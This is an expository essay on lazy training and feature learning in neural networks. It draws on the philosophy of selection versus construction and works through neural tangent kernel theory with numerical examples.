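# Lazy Training and Feature Learning: Does Training a Neural Network Select Features or Build Them?

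## Features, gradient descent and the question at issue

Lazy training and feature learning are two ways a neural network can fit its data. In lazy training, the network finds a good combination of features that its random starting weights had already determined. In feature learning, the features themselves change. The distinction arose in the mathematical theory of deep learning around 2018. It bears on the more general question of whether complicated things come to exist because a process selects them from a stock of variants or because it builds them.

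### Networks and training

A neural network is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for each of several hundred kinds of object. The output also depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The function is usually written f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights. In the simplest design, which the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes, the network is a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each function is a layer, and the number of layers is the depth. The last layer produces the output, and the layers before it are called hidden layers. Each number in a layer's output comes from one unit, or neuron. A unit typically computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and then applies a simple nonlinear function, often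 the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

Width is the number of units in a hidden layer. Modern networks are very wide. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) gives the example of a 28-layer classifier of small images whose second set of hidden outputs contains more than 50 times as many numbers as the image.

Before training starts, programmers set the weights at random, commonly drawing them from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. They use random values because units in a layer that all began with identical weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical. An untrained network therefore already computes something. Each of its units responds more to some inputs than to others, and the random draw determines which.

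Training then needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data, such as the average squared gap between its outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In symbols, each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the list of those sensitivities and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this process is hidden. An experimenter knows the architecture, the data and the update rule, and can record every weight and every unit's output at every step. Researchers can therefore inspect the history of any part of a network in a way they cannot for an organ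 or a language. Networks are hard to understand because the interactions within them are complex.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model. For text, the loss at this stage measures how well the model predicts what comes next. In post-training, they refine the base model, for example by training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding some of its outputs and penalising others (reinforcement learning). The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Using automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Pretraining begins from random weights, while post-training begins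 from the pretrained weights, so the question of what was there at the start differs between the stages and may have different answers.

### Functions that stay put and functions that move

The word "feature" is older than neural networks, and an ordinary regression shows what it means. Suppose someone has three measurements, y = 1 at x = 0, y = 2 at x = 1 and y = 5 at x = 2, and wants a curve through them. A standard choice is a weighted sum of three functions:

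w₀·1 + w₁·x + w₂·x²

The functions 1, x and x² are the features. The analyst picked them before looking at the measurements, and fitting the curve only finds the weights, which here are 1, 0 and 1. Other measurements would change the weights but not the features. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), treat this as the typical linear model. It is linear in its weights, though the curve can bend as much as the features allow. For squared error, an exact formula gives the best weights, so gradient descent isn't needed. The difficulty is in choosing good features beforehand, and for a problem like recognising animals in photographs, no one knows how to write them down.

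A small network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units works similarly. Each unit computes max(0, ax + b), which is zero on one side of the point x = −b/a and a sloping line on the other. The network multiplies each of these bent lines by an output weight w and adds the results. If training adjusts only the w's and leaves every a and b at its random starting value, it is regression again, with random bent lines in place of 1, x and x². If training also adjusts a and b, the bends move, so the functions being added change too.

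A single step of gradient descent shows both effects. Let one unit have a = 1, b = −1 and w = 2, so that its bend lies at x = 1 and its contribution at x = 3 is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. Let the right answer at x = 3 be 5. A tiny increase in w or b raises the output there by 2 times as much, and a tiny increase in a raises it by 6 times as much. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01, the step adds 0.02 to w, 0.02 to b and 0.06 to a. The output rises to about 4.44. Part of that gain is reweighting, because the larger w scales up the same bent line. The rest comes from the changes to a and b, which made the line steeper and shifted its bend from 1 to about 0.92.

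In a network with a single unit, the bend has to move noticeably for the output to change much. With a million units, each can shift imperceptibly and the shifts can still add up to the needed change in output. Simon and colleagues recount that when theorists first trained very wide networks in the standard mathematical limit, they found that the weights and the hidden units' outputs hardly changed while the network's output changed a great deal.

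### Two things that "feature" can mean

On one natural reading, a hidden feature is the output of an internal unit as a function of the input, like the bent line above. This definition needs to be broadened slightly, because a single unit can respond to unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a unit in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They therefore count any direction in a layer, meaning any weighted combination of its units, as a feature.

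The other reading assigns a feature to each weight. The tangent feature of a weight is the rate at which the network's output changes as that weight changes, as a function of the input. The small unit above has three weights, so it has three tangent features. For w it is the bent line itself. For b it is a step, zero to the left of x = 1 and 2 to the right. For a it is zero to the left and 2x to the right. (The multipliers 2, 2 and 6 in the worked step are these three functions evaluated at x = 3.) The tangent features for b and a jump at the bend, which no ReLU unit's output does, so they are not hidden features of this network or of any other like it. A large network has far more weights than units, and therefore far more tangent features than hidden features. A small change to the weights changes the output by approximately a weighted sum of tangent features. The theory of lazy training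 relies on this approximation, and its central object, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar two inputs are in their tangent features.

Simon and colleagues call the definition of feature learning much debated and list the formal definition of a feature among the field's open problems. They write that everyone agrees on a minimum condition, which concerns hidden features: the hidden units' outputs on a given input must change from their initial values. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin instead use the tangent sense and take learning a representation to mean that the tangent features come to depend on the data.

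Even in the toy case, features can change in one sense but not the other. If w grows from 2 to 6 while a and b stay the same, the unit's bent line doesn't change, but the tangent features of a and b triple in height. Whether a particular feature was present before training also depends on which sense is meant, since a network might have no unit that responds to some object and still have tangent features that could be combined to produce a response to it.

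### The question

Olah and colleagues also found a unit in InceptionV1 that they believe detects dogs' heads from any angle. They searched for the input that would activate the unit most strongly and got a geometrically impossible but recognisably dog-like image. The photographs that activated it most also supported their interpretation. When they traced the connections backwards, they could see the network assembling the dog head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

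Before training, the unit that now detects dogs had random weights. Perhaps the very large random draw happened to include something close to a dog detector, and training favoured it over its neighbours. Or perhaps there was nothing like one at the start, and training formed it over many steps, each depending on the photographs the network had seen. We can't tell which happened from the finished network's wiring alone, because a detector that arose by chance could in principle have drawn on eyes and snouts in the same way.

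John Wentworth discussed this example in *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. (The hypothesis concerns small subnetworks of a random network that, trained alone, could match the whole network.) Wentworth thought it implausible that a random network contains a neuron that reliably detects dogs. The number of possible functions grows so fast with their complexity that no network is large enough for its random units to cover most of them. Wentworth thought a random network was much more likely to contain something as simple as an edge detector.

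Several commenters objected to the word "contains". A network with no dog neuron might have a weighted combination of neurons that responds to dogs, which gradient descent could easily find. Or it might have a subnetwork that would detect dogs if its connections to the rest of the network were cut. Wentworth replied that cutting connections changes what the remaining units compute. He asked readers to imagine a network with connections of every strength between every pair of units. Deleting connections could turn it into any circuit of that size, including a dog detector, but it would be odd to say that the original network had anything useful in it. The reply seems right as far as it goes. If "contains" is defined loosely enough, the network contains every feature from the start, and saying so doesn't help explain how it comes to detect dogs.

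The difference affects where to look when explaining a trained network. If training favoured a detector that already existed, the initial weights explain its particular form, and another random draw might have produced a different detector or none. The data would explain only why it succeeded. If training formed the detector, it would be better to study the data and the network's intermediate states, to see which parts appeared first and what they made possible. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, has argued for years that interpretability research neglects this history. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), Saphra warned that structures which look important in a language model may be vestigial, left over from an earlier phase and no longer in use. Someone who sees only the finished model could spend a long time looking for their function. In an earlier essay for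 The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra gave that name to the habit of studying only the final state, and argued that without the developmental record it is hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story.

Simon and colleagues review a good deal of evidence that training the same network from several random starts produces similar internal representations. This similarity does not show that the start contributes little or that training built the shared features, since we would expect it whether training builds features or selects them. As the same review notes, in simplified models whose features are random and never change, similarity follows from the law of large numbers, because two large enough random collections of functions are nearly alike as wholes.

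In lazy training, the tangent features barely change, so the network behaves like a regression over fixed functions. In feature learning, also known as the rich regime, the features change substantially and come to depend on the data. Karkada shows that for wide networks these regimes are the ends of a continuous scale, and real networks of finite width can fall anywhere along it. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy (2025)* argues that the terms "lazy" and "rich" are too coarse to describe the various ways features can change.

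It is open to dispute whether lazy training selects features and feature learning constructs them, though that is the natural way to match the two regimes to the two stories about the dog detector. Wentworth accepts something like the first claim, and describes the training of large networks as picking a winner from the functions that small adjustments to the starting weights can reach. But those functions are all the possible weighted sums of tangent features, and it is far from obvious that a sum nobody had formed before training counts as a variant that already existed. The claim about feature learning is complicated by the paper that introduced the term "lazy training", Chizat, Oyallon and Bach's *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). Its closing discussion credits networks that are not lazy, whose neurons do move, with "high-dimensional feature selection". Statisticians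 use that phrase for working out which input variables matter, so it may be no more than a borrowed term, but it does apply the word "selection" to the regime that the natural pairing associates with construction.

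## What makes a process selection or construction

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober asks why every child in a certain classroom reads at third-grade level. What he calls a developmental explanation describes the teaching and practice that brought each child to that level. A selectional explanation is that the school tested applicants and admitted only those who already read at third-grade level. This fully explains the make-up of the class, but it does not explain how any of the children learned to read.

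A school could do both, admitting promising readers and then teaching them, but the two explanations have different consequences. If the school selected, there should be applicants it turned away, and the pupils should have read as well when they arrived as they do now. If the school taught them, earlier records should show them reading worse. Sober also concluded that selection never explains why a particular individual has its traits. This is still disputed. Birch (2012) rejects the argument in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, while *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (2019) defends it.

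The biologist Richard Lewontin applied a similar distinction to theories of historical change. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call a theory transformational if it explains change in a collection by the same change in each member. The population of stars, for example, evolves because each star passes through a fixed series of stages, becoming a red giant, then a white dwarf, and finally burning out. Lamarck's account of giraffes is also transformational, since in it each giraffe stretches its own neck. Darwin's theory is variational. Giraffes start with necks of different lengths, the long-necked ones leave more offspring, and the average neck lengthens although no giraffe's neck has changed.

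Darwin's theory also includes the claim that mutations, whatever their causes, arise without regard to what the organism needs, and that the environment sorts the resulting variants afterwards. The random starting weights of a neural network resemble mutations in this respect, because they are drawn without reference to the data.

Transformational theories are a poorer match for what might happen to a network's features. In the theories Levins and Lewontin have in mind, the outside world does little more than trigger a sequence that unfolds from within. A dog detector that formed in response to thousands of photographs would not develop that way, and Levins and Lewontin deny that real organisms do either. Fruit flies with normal genes grow about 1,100 light-receptor cells in the eye at 15°C but only 750 at 30°C. In some strains a heat shock alters the wing veins, but only during one critical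 four-hour period. Such development depends throughout on both the surroundings and the state left by earlier steps, and it is the better model for construction in a network.

### Selection and construction in living tissue

The immune system looks like a variational process, though Levins and Lewontin thought the evolution of organisms was the only one known. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, describes two theories immunologists once had of why the body produces antibodies that fit an intruder. On the "instructionist" theory, the intruder presses its shape onto an antibody that can take any form. On the selectionist theory, which Niels Jerne proposed in 1955, the body makes an enormous variety of antibodies at random beforehand and then multiplies whichever one happens to fit. Either process would produce a well-fitting antibody, so the fit alone could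 not show which theory was right.

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about synapses, the connections between neurons. The theory of neural selection holds that neurons first grow too many synapses, largely at random and without regard to use. Activity then determines which survive, and the cycle repeats. The theory of neural construction holds that activity causes the growth itself. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps fire another, the connection between them strengthens, perhaps because the first neuron's endings spread over more of the second. When growth follows use in this way, there are fewer surplus synapses to remove.

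The best-known evidence for neural selection comes from kittens. In a normal cat, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel covered one eye of newborn kittens for several months and found that the vast majority of these cells then responded only to the other eye. The covered eye lost its connections because the open eye's connections were active. Disuse alone does not explain the loss, since kittens reared in the dark, with neither eye in use, kept roughly the normal share of two-eyed cells. Antonini and Stryker later found that, within a week, the nerve fibres serving the covered eye were shorter and less branched than those serving the open eye. The open eye's fibres had also grown longer and more branched than a normal kitten's, which selection alone would not produce. Garson concludes that the brain uses both selection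 and construction, often at the same time, and that nobody knows which is more common.

To distinguish selection from construction, Garson defines selection as differential retention within a population, meaning that some members last, or keep their strength, better than others. A population is a collection whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. This definition does not require reproduction, though Garson (2016) acknowledges in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that some philosophers of biology do require it. By their standard, no feature of a neural network could undergo selection, because features have no offspring. Garson's broader definition leaves open whether features can undergo selection.

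The condition about populations is meant to exclude cases like rocks on a beach, where waves wear away the softer rocks until only hard ones remain. The rocks vary in hardness and some survive longer than others, but no rock's survival depends on any other's, so Garson calls them a mere aggregate. Karen Neander suggested a harder case, in which the rocks lie in a heap and the hard ones grind down the soft ones as the waves move them. Garson concedes that this case is trickier and replies with a further condition borrowed from John Matthewson, that in a clear case of a population each member affects many others and not only its immediate neighbours.

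Garson's condition excludes some cases that most biologists would call natural selection. Suppose two strains of bacteria share a test tube with unlimited food, and one divides faster. Lewontin treated the rise of the faster strain as natural selection, but by Garson's definition it is not, because the strains do not affect each other. Sober's classroom also fails Garson's condition if the school has room for everyone who passes the test, since each child's admission is then independent of the others', just as each rock's survival is. If the school instead has thirty places and takes the thirty best readers, the children do compete. Sober's category of selectional explanation is therefore wider than Garson's category of selection.

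### Crick's objection

Francis Crick thought the idea of neural selection was empty. Any theory of how the brain's wiring matures has to explain why some synapses strengthen while others weaken or disappear. If that is all "selection" means, Crick wrote in 1989, "almost everybody's theory could be called a theory of synaptic selection". The same objection applies to artificial neural networks, because gradient descent makes some weights larger and others smaller in every network it trains. In this loose sense all training is selection, so the word can't be used to distinguish lazy training from feature learning.

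Garson answers with an example of four neurons. Neuron A connects to C, and neuron B connects to D. A and C are often active together, so their synapse strengthens. B and D are not, so theirs weakens. One synapse has done better than the other, but neither affected the other, and the result would have been the same if they had been in different people's brains. This is not selection, so the term does exclude some processes. Anyone who claims that selection has occurred must say which items form the population and how they affect one another.

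The choice of items matters because a process can be selection at one level but not at another. Garson imagines one neuron that readily grows new synapses and another that rarely does. Growing more synapses doesn't help any existing synapse last, so there is no selection among synapses. But it may help the neuron avoid the cell death that removes many neurons during development, in which case there is selection among neurons. In an artificial neural network, the items could be single weights, hidden features, tangent features or whole subnetworks.

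The reply to Crick works for selection, but it leaves Garson's notion of construction rather broad. Garson counts strengthening the synapse between A and C as construction, although the synapse already existed. The equivalent in a neural network is reweighting, which forms nothing new. So showing that a process is not selection does not show that it constructs anything.

### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any process that ends with a useful feature.

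- Were the variants there beforehand? The antibody theories disagreed about exactly this. The variants need not have arisen at random, though in the standard examples they did. They do need to have existed before the stage of training under discussion, in some sense stricter than that the network could have come to have them.
- Do they stay unchanged? In a variational process the proportions change and the members do not. A feature that keeps its form while its weight grows passes. A feature that comes to respond to different inputs fails, even if the unit that computes it is the same unit.
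- Are they retained or amplified because of their effects? Suppose a school admitted children by lottery and all the winners happened to read well. The good readers would have been there beforehand and would not have changed, but their reading would not explain why they were in the room.
- Do they compete? The clearest case is one where a gain for one variant causes a loss for another, as with the two eyes of the kitten. Strictly, Garson requires only that the variants affect one another's persistence, and allows that they may do so by helping one another.

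A process that passes all four tests is selection by both Sober's standard and Garson's. To count as construction, a process must fail the first two tests, and the data must have directed the change. The second requirement excludes a feature that drifted at random into a new form, which would also fail those two tests. The examples so far are classified as follows.

| Case | There beforehand? | Unchanged? | Kept for their effects? | Competing? |
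|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission test, limited places | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admission test, unlimited places | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lessons for every child | No | No | No | No |
| Rocks scattered on a beach | Yes | Nearly | Yes | No |
| Kitten's synapses, one eye covered | Mostly | No, the survivors grow | Yes | Yes |
| Two separate synapses under Hebb's rule | Yes | Apart from strength | Yes | No |

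### Measuring reweighting and feature change

The second test has a quantitative counterpart in the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price introduced in 1970. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it for a population of several types. Let q be the list of the types' frequencies, which add up to one, and θ the list of their trait values. A dot between two lists means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so the average trait is q·θ. With Δ for a change and a prime for a new value, the change in the average is

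Δ(q·θ) = Δq·θ + q′·Δθ

The first term is the change in frequencies times the old trait values, and the second is the new frequencies times the change in trait values. If a school raises its average reading score only by admitting better readers, the whole rise is in the first term, whereas if it keeps the same pupils and teaches them, the rise is all in the second.

The last layer of a simple network is also a weighted sum. If w is the list of output weights and φ the list of hidden features' values at some input, the output there is w·φ. Training changes it by w′·φ′ − w·φ. Adding and subtracting w′·φ gives an equation of the same form:

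Δ(w·φ) = Δw·φ + w′·Δφ

The first term is reweighting and the second is feature change.

Suppose a network has two features, with weights (0.5, 0.5) and values (1, 2) at a certain input. Its output there is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Training changes the weights to (0.4, 0.8) and the second feature's value from 2 to 3, so the output rises by 1.3 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8. Reweighting the original features contributed −0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.5 of that rise, and the change in the second feature contributed 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. By this calculation, most of the rise came from feature change.

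That conclusion depends on the order of the calculation. We could equally well change the features first, at the old weights, and then the weights, at the new feature values. Feature change then contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and reweighting contributes −0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.8, so the shares swap. They swap because of an interaction of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which exists only because the second feature's weight and value both grew. Without it, each source contributes 0.5. Frank's form of the equation includes the interaction in the second term, but this is a convention and is not evidence about causes.

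The difficulty shrinks when the steps are small, because the interaction is a product of two changes. In the previous section's example of one training step on a single ReLU unit, the output weight rose from 2 to 2.02 and the bent line's value at x = 3 rose from 2 to 2.2. If we count the reweighting first, it accounts for 0.040 of the total gain of 0.444, and feature change accounts for 0.404. Reversing the order moves only 0.004 from one to the other. An experimenter who records every step can add up the two contributions over training and get a nearly unambiguous answer, which isn't possible from comparing only the first and last networks.

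Another weakness of the split is that it counts rescaling a feature as changing it. If a feature's value doubles at every input while its output weight halves, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the equation shows a large feature change and an equal and opposite reweighting. Likewise, the second feature in the illustration might have become 1.5 times as large at every input, which would mean that an old feature grew rather than that a new one formed. To tell whether a feature has taken a new form, researchers therefore have to compare its pattern of responses across many inputs, setting aside overall size.

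Network weights also differ from frequencies. Frequencies can't be negative, and because they add up to one, a type can gain share only if others lose it. Network weights can be negative, in which case the network subtracts the feature, and their sum can change. In the illustration it rose from 1 to 1.2. One weight can grow without any other shrinking, so we need separate evidence that features compete. Selection also multiplies each type's frequency by its relative fitness, so a type at zero stays at zero. Ordinary gradient descent adds an update to an output weight and can raise it from zero, although in some networks weights do grow in proportion to their size.

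### Why mathematical equivalence does not settle the matter

Several mathematical arguments connect gradient descent to natural selection, and they might seem to make these tests unnecessary. Frank's begins with the first term of the Price equation. With a single trait, that term equals the trait's variance in the population multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. With many traits it becomes M f, where f is a list of slopes and M is a table of the traits' variances and covariances. Gradient descent also multiplies a list of slopes, the gradient, by the learning rate. As the members of a population become more alike, the slopes fitted across them approach the gradient at the average member. Frank therefore treats natural selection and gradient descent as two cases of one law, and adds terms for noise and for effects such as momentum to include other training methods.

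Blind mutation and selection can also imitate gradient descent more directly, even though gradient descent calculates its direction in advance. Suppose a procedure repeatedly changes all of a network's weights slightly at random, keeping each change if the loss falls and discarding it otherwise. For very small changes, the effect on the loss depends only on how far the change points along the gradient. Movement perpendicular to the gradient is equally likely in opposite directions, so it averages out. The average step therefore points straight down the gradient, as in gradient descent, though its length and noise may differ.

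The mathematics in both arguments is sound, but neither shows that training selects features. Lazy training and feature learning both use gradient descent, so if the equivalence made training a selection process, it would do so in both regimes and would not explain the difference between them.

The mutation procedure also selects among entire networks with slightly different weights, while the question about the dog detector concerns features inside one network. Larger units can be selected while their parts are constructed, as Garson's example of the two neurons showed.

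The form of an update also doesn't show whether there was a population. Frank points out that M, f and the remaining terms are enough to calculate the new average, and that further information about the frequencies makes no difference to it. The law can therefore cover a single network with no rivals. The first test requires that variants existed, and we can't infer this just because an update fits the law. Natural selection and plain gradient descent differ in what determines M. In natural selection, M reflects variation that is actually present, and selection can't lengthen necks in a population whose necks are all the same length. In plain gradient descent, M is just the learning rate, and the network can move in a direction in which no alternative version of it has ever existed.

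Even natural selection produces new things when it runs for long enough. No early population of animals contained a vertebrate eye. Eyes evolved over many generations as selection acted on small variants of existing light-sensitive organs and mutation supplied more variants. Similarly, even if every step of gradient descent counted as selection among tiny changes, the whole run could still construct features that were absent from the initial pool. The result of the first test therefore depends on which part of training it covers. For the dog detector, the test covers training from the random weights onward.

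## How lazy training fits data with features fixed at the start

The theory of very wide networks describes what happens to the features in lazy training, which we need to know to apply the four tests. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel of that name and proved that it stays constant while an infinitely wide network trains. Six months later, *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* argued that the scale of the network's output causes laziness, and that this scale can be large in a network of any width.

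### The linearization

A smooth curve looks almost straight under enough magnification. In the same way, while the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, a network's output is almost linear in them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σₚ gₚ(x) · (θₚ − θ₀ₚ)

The sum runs over all the weights, and gₚ(x) is the tangent feature of weight p at the start. The right-hand side is the linearization, a regression in which tangent features replace 1, x and x², and the distances the weights have moved replace the coefficients. Unlike an ordinary regression, it starts from the untrained network's output f(x; θ₀), so it only has to fit the difference between that output and the right answers.

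For the single training step on a ReLU unit in the first section, multiplying each tangent feature by the change in its weight and adding the products gives a predicted gain of 2 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.06 = 0.44. The actual gain was 0.004 larger because the tangent features changed during the step.

Any smooth model stays close to its linearization early in training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* calls training lazy when the two stay close until training stops.

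### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose gradient descent takes a step on a single example x′. Each weight moves in proportion to its tangent feature at x′. Each of those moves then changes the output at any other input x in proportion to the same weight's tangent feature at x. Adding up the effects of all the weights gives the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σₚ gₚ(x) · gₚ(x′)

If the loss is half the squared error, a gradient step on x′ changes the output at x by about −η · K(x, x′) · e, where e is the output at x′ minus the right answer. *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Kunin, 2025) describes the kernel as how a step on one data point affects the output at another.

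For the ReLU unit, K(3, 3) = 2² + 2² + 6² = 44. With an error of −1 at x = 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, this again gives a gain of 0.44. The kernel also determines how learning from one example changes the output at other inputs. At x = 2 the tangent features are 1, 2 and 4, so K(2, 3) = 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 30, and the step raises the output there by about 0.30, although the network has seen no data at x = 2. At x = 0 all three tangent features are zero, so the output there does not change.

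Every network has such a kernel at every moment of training, lazy or not. If the tangent features change, the kernel usually changes too, and predicting the next step requires calculating it again. In lazy training, one calculation at the start is enough.

### How the errors shrink

Suppose there are n training examples and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. If the steps are very small, we can treat training as continuous. Every example then contributes to the change in every error:

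deᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · eⱼ

In matrix form this is de/dt = −K e, where e is the list of errors and K is the n × n table of kernel values. When K is constant, the equation has an exact solution. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the examples that multiplication by K only rescales, each by a number λ called its eigenvalue. An error in such a pattern keeps its shape and shrinks as exp(−λt). Any list of errors is a sum of n such patterns, and each shrinks at its own rate without affecting the others.

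Suppose two examples each have a kernel value of 2 with themselves and 1 with each other. The eigenvector (1, 1), with λ = 3, represents an error common to both examples, and (1, −1), with λ = 1, represents an error in the difference between them. Suppose also that the untrained network outputs 0 for both and the right answers are 3 and 1. The errors are then −3 and −1, which is −2 times the first eigenvector plus −1 times the second. By t = 1, the common part has shrunk in size from 2 to 0.10 and the difference part from 1 to 0.37, so the outputs are 2.53 and 1.27. Their average is almost right, but they are still too close together.

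On real data the rates differ far more. For 512 images of handwritten digits and a network 10,000 units wide, Jacot and colleagues calculated the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The top pattern is nearly constant across the images, so an error common to all of them would shrink about 40 times as fast as an error along the next pattern. They then trained networks on a target that differed from their starting output only along the second pattern. In theory, an infinitely wide network should move to such a target in a straight line through the space of functions. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 strayed from the line, the wider ones less. The narrower networks also converged faster, which Jacot and colleagues attributed to growth of the kernel during training.

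A lazy network may not learn patterns with very small eigenvalues in any practical amount of training time. This can be useful because those patterns are often mostly noise, which is a reason to stop training early. As a result, a lazy network with enough weights to fit its data exactly may not do so in practice.

### Where training ends

If all the eigenvalues are positive and training continues indefinitely, every error on the training examples goes to zero. The outputs at other inputs follow from the way the weights moved. Each step moved them along the lists of tangent features at the training examples, so the total movement is a weighted sum of those lists. The trained network is therefore

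f(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ βⱼ · K(x, xⱼ)

where the coefficients β = K⁻¹(y − f₀) are the ones that make the training outputs right, with y the list of answers and f₀ the list of starting outputs. This is kernel regression. It predicts by comparing a new input with each training example and adding up the similarities, suitably weighted. In the two-example case the coefficients are 5/3 and −1/3, so if a new input has kernel value 1 with both examples and a starting output of zero, its trained output is 4/3.

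Many combinations of tangent features would fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent reaches the one that requires the least total movement of the weights. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this with polynomials. When the higher-degree terms are scaled to be smaller, they need larger coefficients to have the same effect, so training fits what it can with the low-degree terms and uses the higher-degree terms for the rest.

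The random starting weights affect this end point in two ways. They determine f(x; θ₀), part of which remains in the trained function at inputs away from the data. They also determine the tangent features, and through them the kernel. But Jacot and colleagues proved that as width grows, the kernel approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the starting weights. Two very wide networks with different random draws therefore have almost the same kernel, even though their tangent features differ weight by weight. The next section discusses whether features this replaceable can be selected.

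The limiting kernel is also a sum of two parts, one from the last layer's weights and one from the weights in all earlier layers. Lazy training is therefore more than a regression on the last hidden layer, because the earlier weights also contribute to the fit, even though the outputs of the units they feed hardly change.

### Why width makes training lazy

Consider one hidden layer of m units with the output

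f(x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ wⱼ · hⱼ(x)

where the h's are the hidden features and the starting weights are all of roughly size 1. The factor 1/√m keeps the starting output at a reasonable size. The m terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about √m, and dividing by √m brings it back to about 1.

If the width m is 10,000, each weight's tangent feature is about 1/√m = 0.01 in size. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its tangent feature, so over training each weight moves by about 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Unlike the starting terms, which cancelled, these changes add up, because every weight moves in the direction that reduces the error. Together, the 10,000 changes shift the output by about 1, which is enough to fit the data. The total is about 1 at any large width, since m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1.

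The weights inside each unit have also moved by only about 0.01, so its hidden feature and the tangent features barely change. The error in the linearization involves the product of two such moves, multiplied by 1/√m. That is about 0.000001 for one unit and at most 0.01 for all 10,000 together. As the network widens, this total error shrinks towards zero while the change in output stays the same size.

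Jacot and colleagues showed that at infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training in networks of any depth. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the linearization governs training in the same limit. The result is exact only at infinite width, but they found excellent agreement between the predictions of the linearized and original networks at practical sizes, with several architectures, training methods and losses. In one of Jacot and colleagues' experiments with four-layer networks, 200 training steps visibly enlarged the kernel at width 500 but left it almost unchanged at width 10,000.

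Width has this effect only when the output is scaled by 1/√m. Dividing by m instead makes each tangent feature about 1/m in size. If all m weights moved by 1/√m, the output would then change by at most about 1/√m, which is too little to fit the data. The weights therefore have to move by an amount that does not shrink with width, which changes the hidden features too.

### Why a large output scale does the same

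A model with only one weight can train lazily. The model f = α(w² − 1), where α is the output scale, starts at w = 1 with an output of 0. It fits a target of 1 when w² = 1 + 1/α, so w barely moves if α is large. The model's tangent feature is 2αw, which changes by the same percentage as w.

| Output scale α | Final w | Change in tangent feature | Change in kernel | True output at the linearization's solution |
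|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 41% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.049 | 4.9% | 10% | 1.025 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.5% | 1% | 1.0025 |

The last column gives the real model's output at the weight that solves the linearized problem. The linearization, 2α(w − 1), reaches the target of 1 at w = 1 + 1/(2α). When α is large, the weight only has to move a tiny distance to reach the target, and the curve w² is almost straight over that distance.

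*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* generalises this argument by comparing two effects of a training step, the proportion by which it lowers the loss and the proportion by which it changes the tangent features. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than the features change. For squared error, a sufficient condition is that the following number is much smaller than 1:

κ = (distance from starting output to target) × (size of second derivatives) / (size of first derivatives)²

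In the one-weight model, κ = 1 × 2α/(2α)² = 1/(2α), which is 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 for α = 1, 10 and 100. Multiplying a model's output by α divides κ by α if the starting output stays near zero. The paper proves that, under this condition, the weights of almost any smooth model move by an amount proportional to 1/α over a fixed training time, and the model's output differs from the linearized model's by a similar amount.

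A large starting output can force the features to change during training. If the one-weight model were f = αw² with α = 100, its output would start at 100. To reach the target of 1, w would have to fall to 0.1, and the tangent feature would shrink by 90%. Experimenters therefore often subtract the network's starting output from its later outputs, or start with pairs of identical units whose output weights have opposite signs, so that they cancel.

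A large scale can come from large starting weights instead of an explicit multiplier. In a ReLU network with two layers of weights and no constant terms, doubling every starting weight makes the output four times as large, which has the same effect as multiplying α by four. Kunin notes that making one layer's starting weights large relative to the other's also changes how much the features move.

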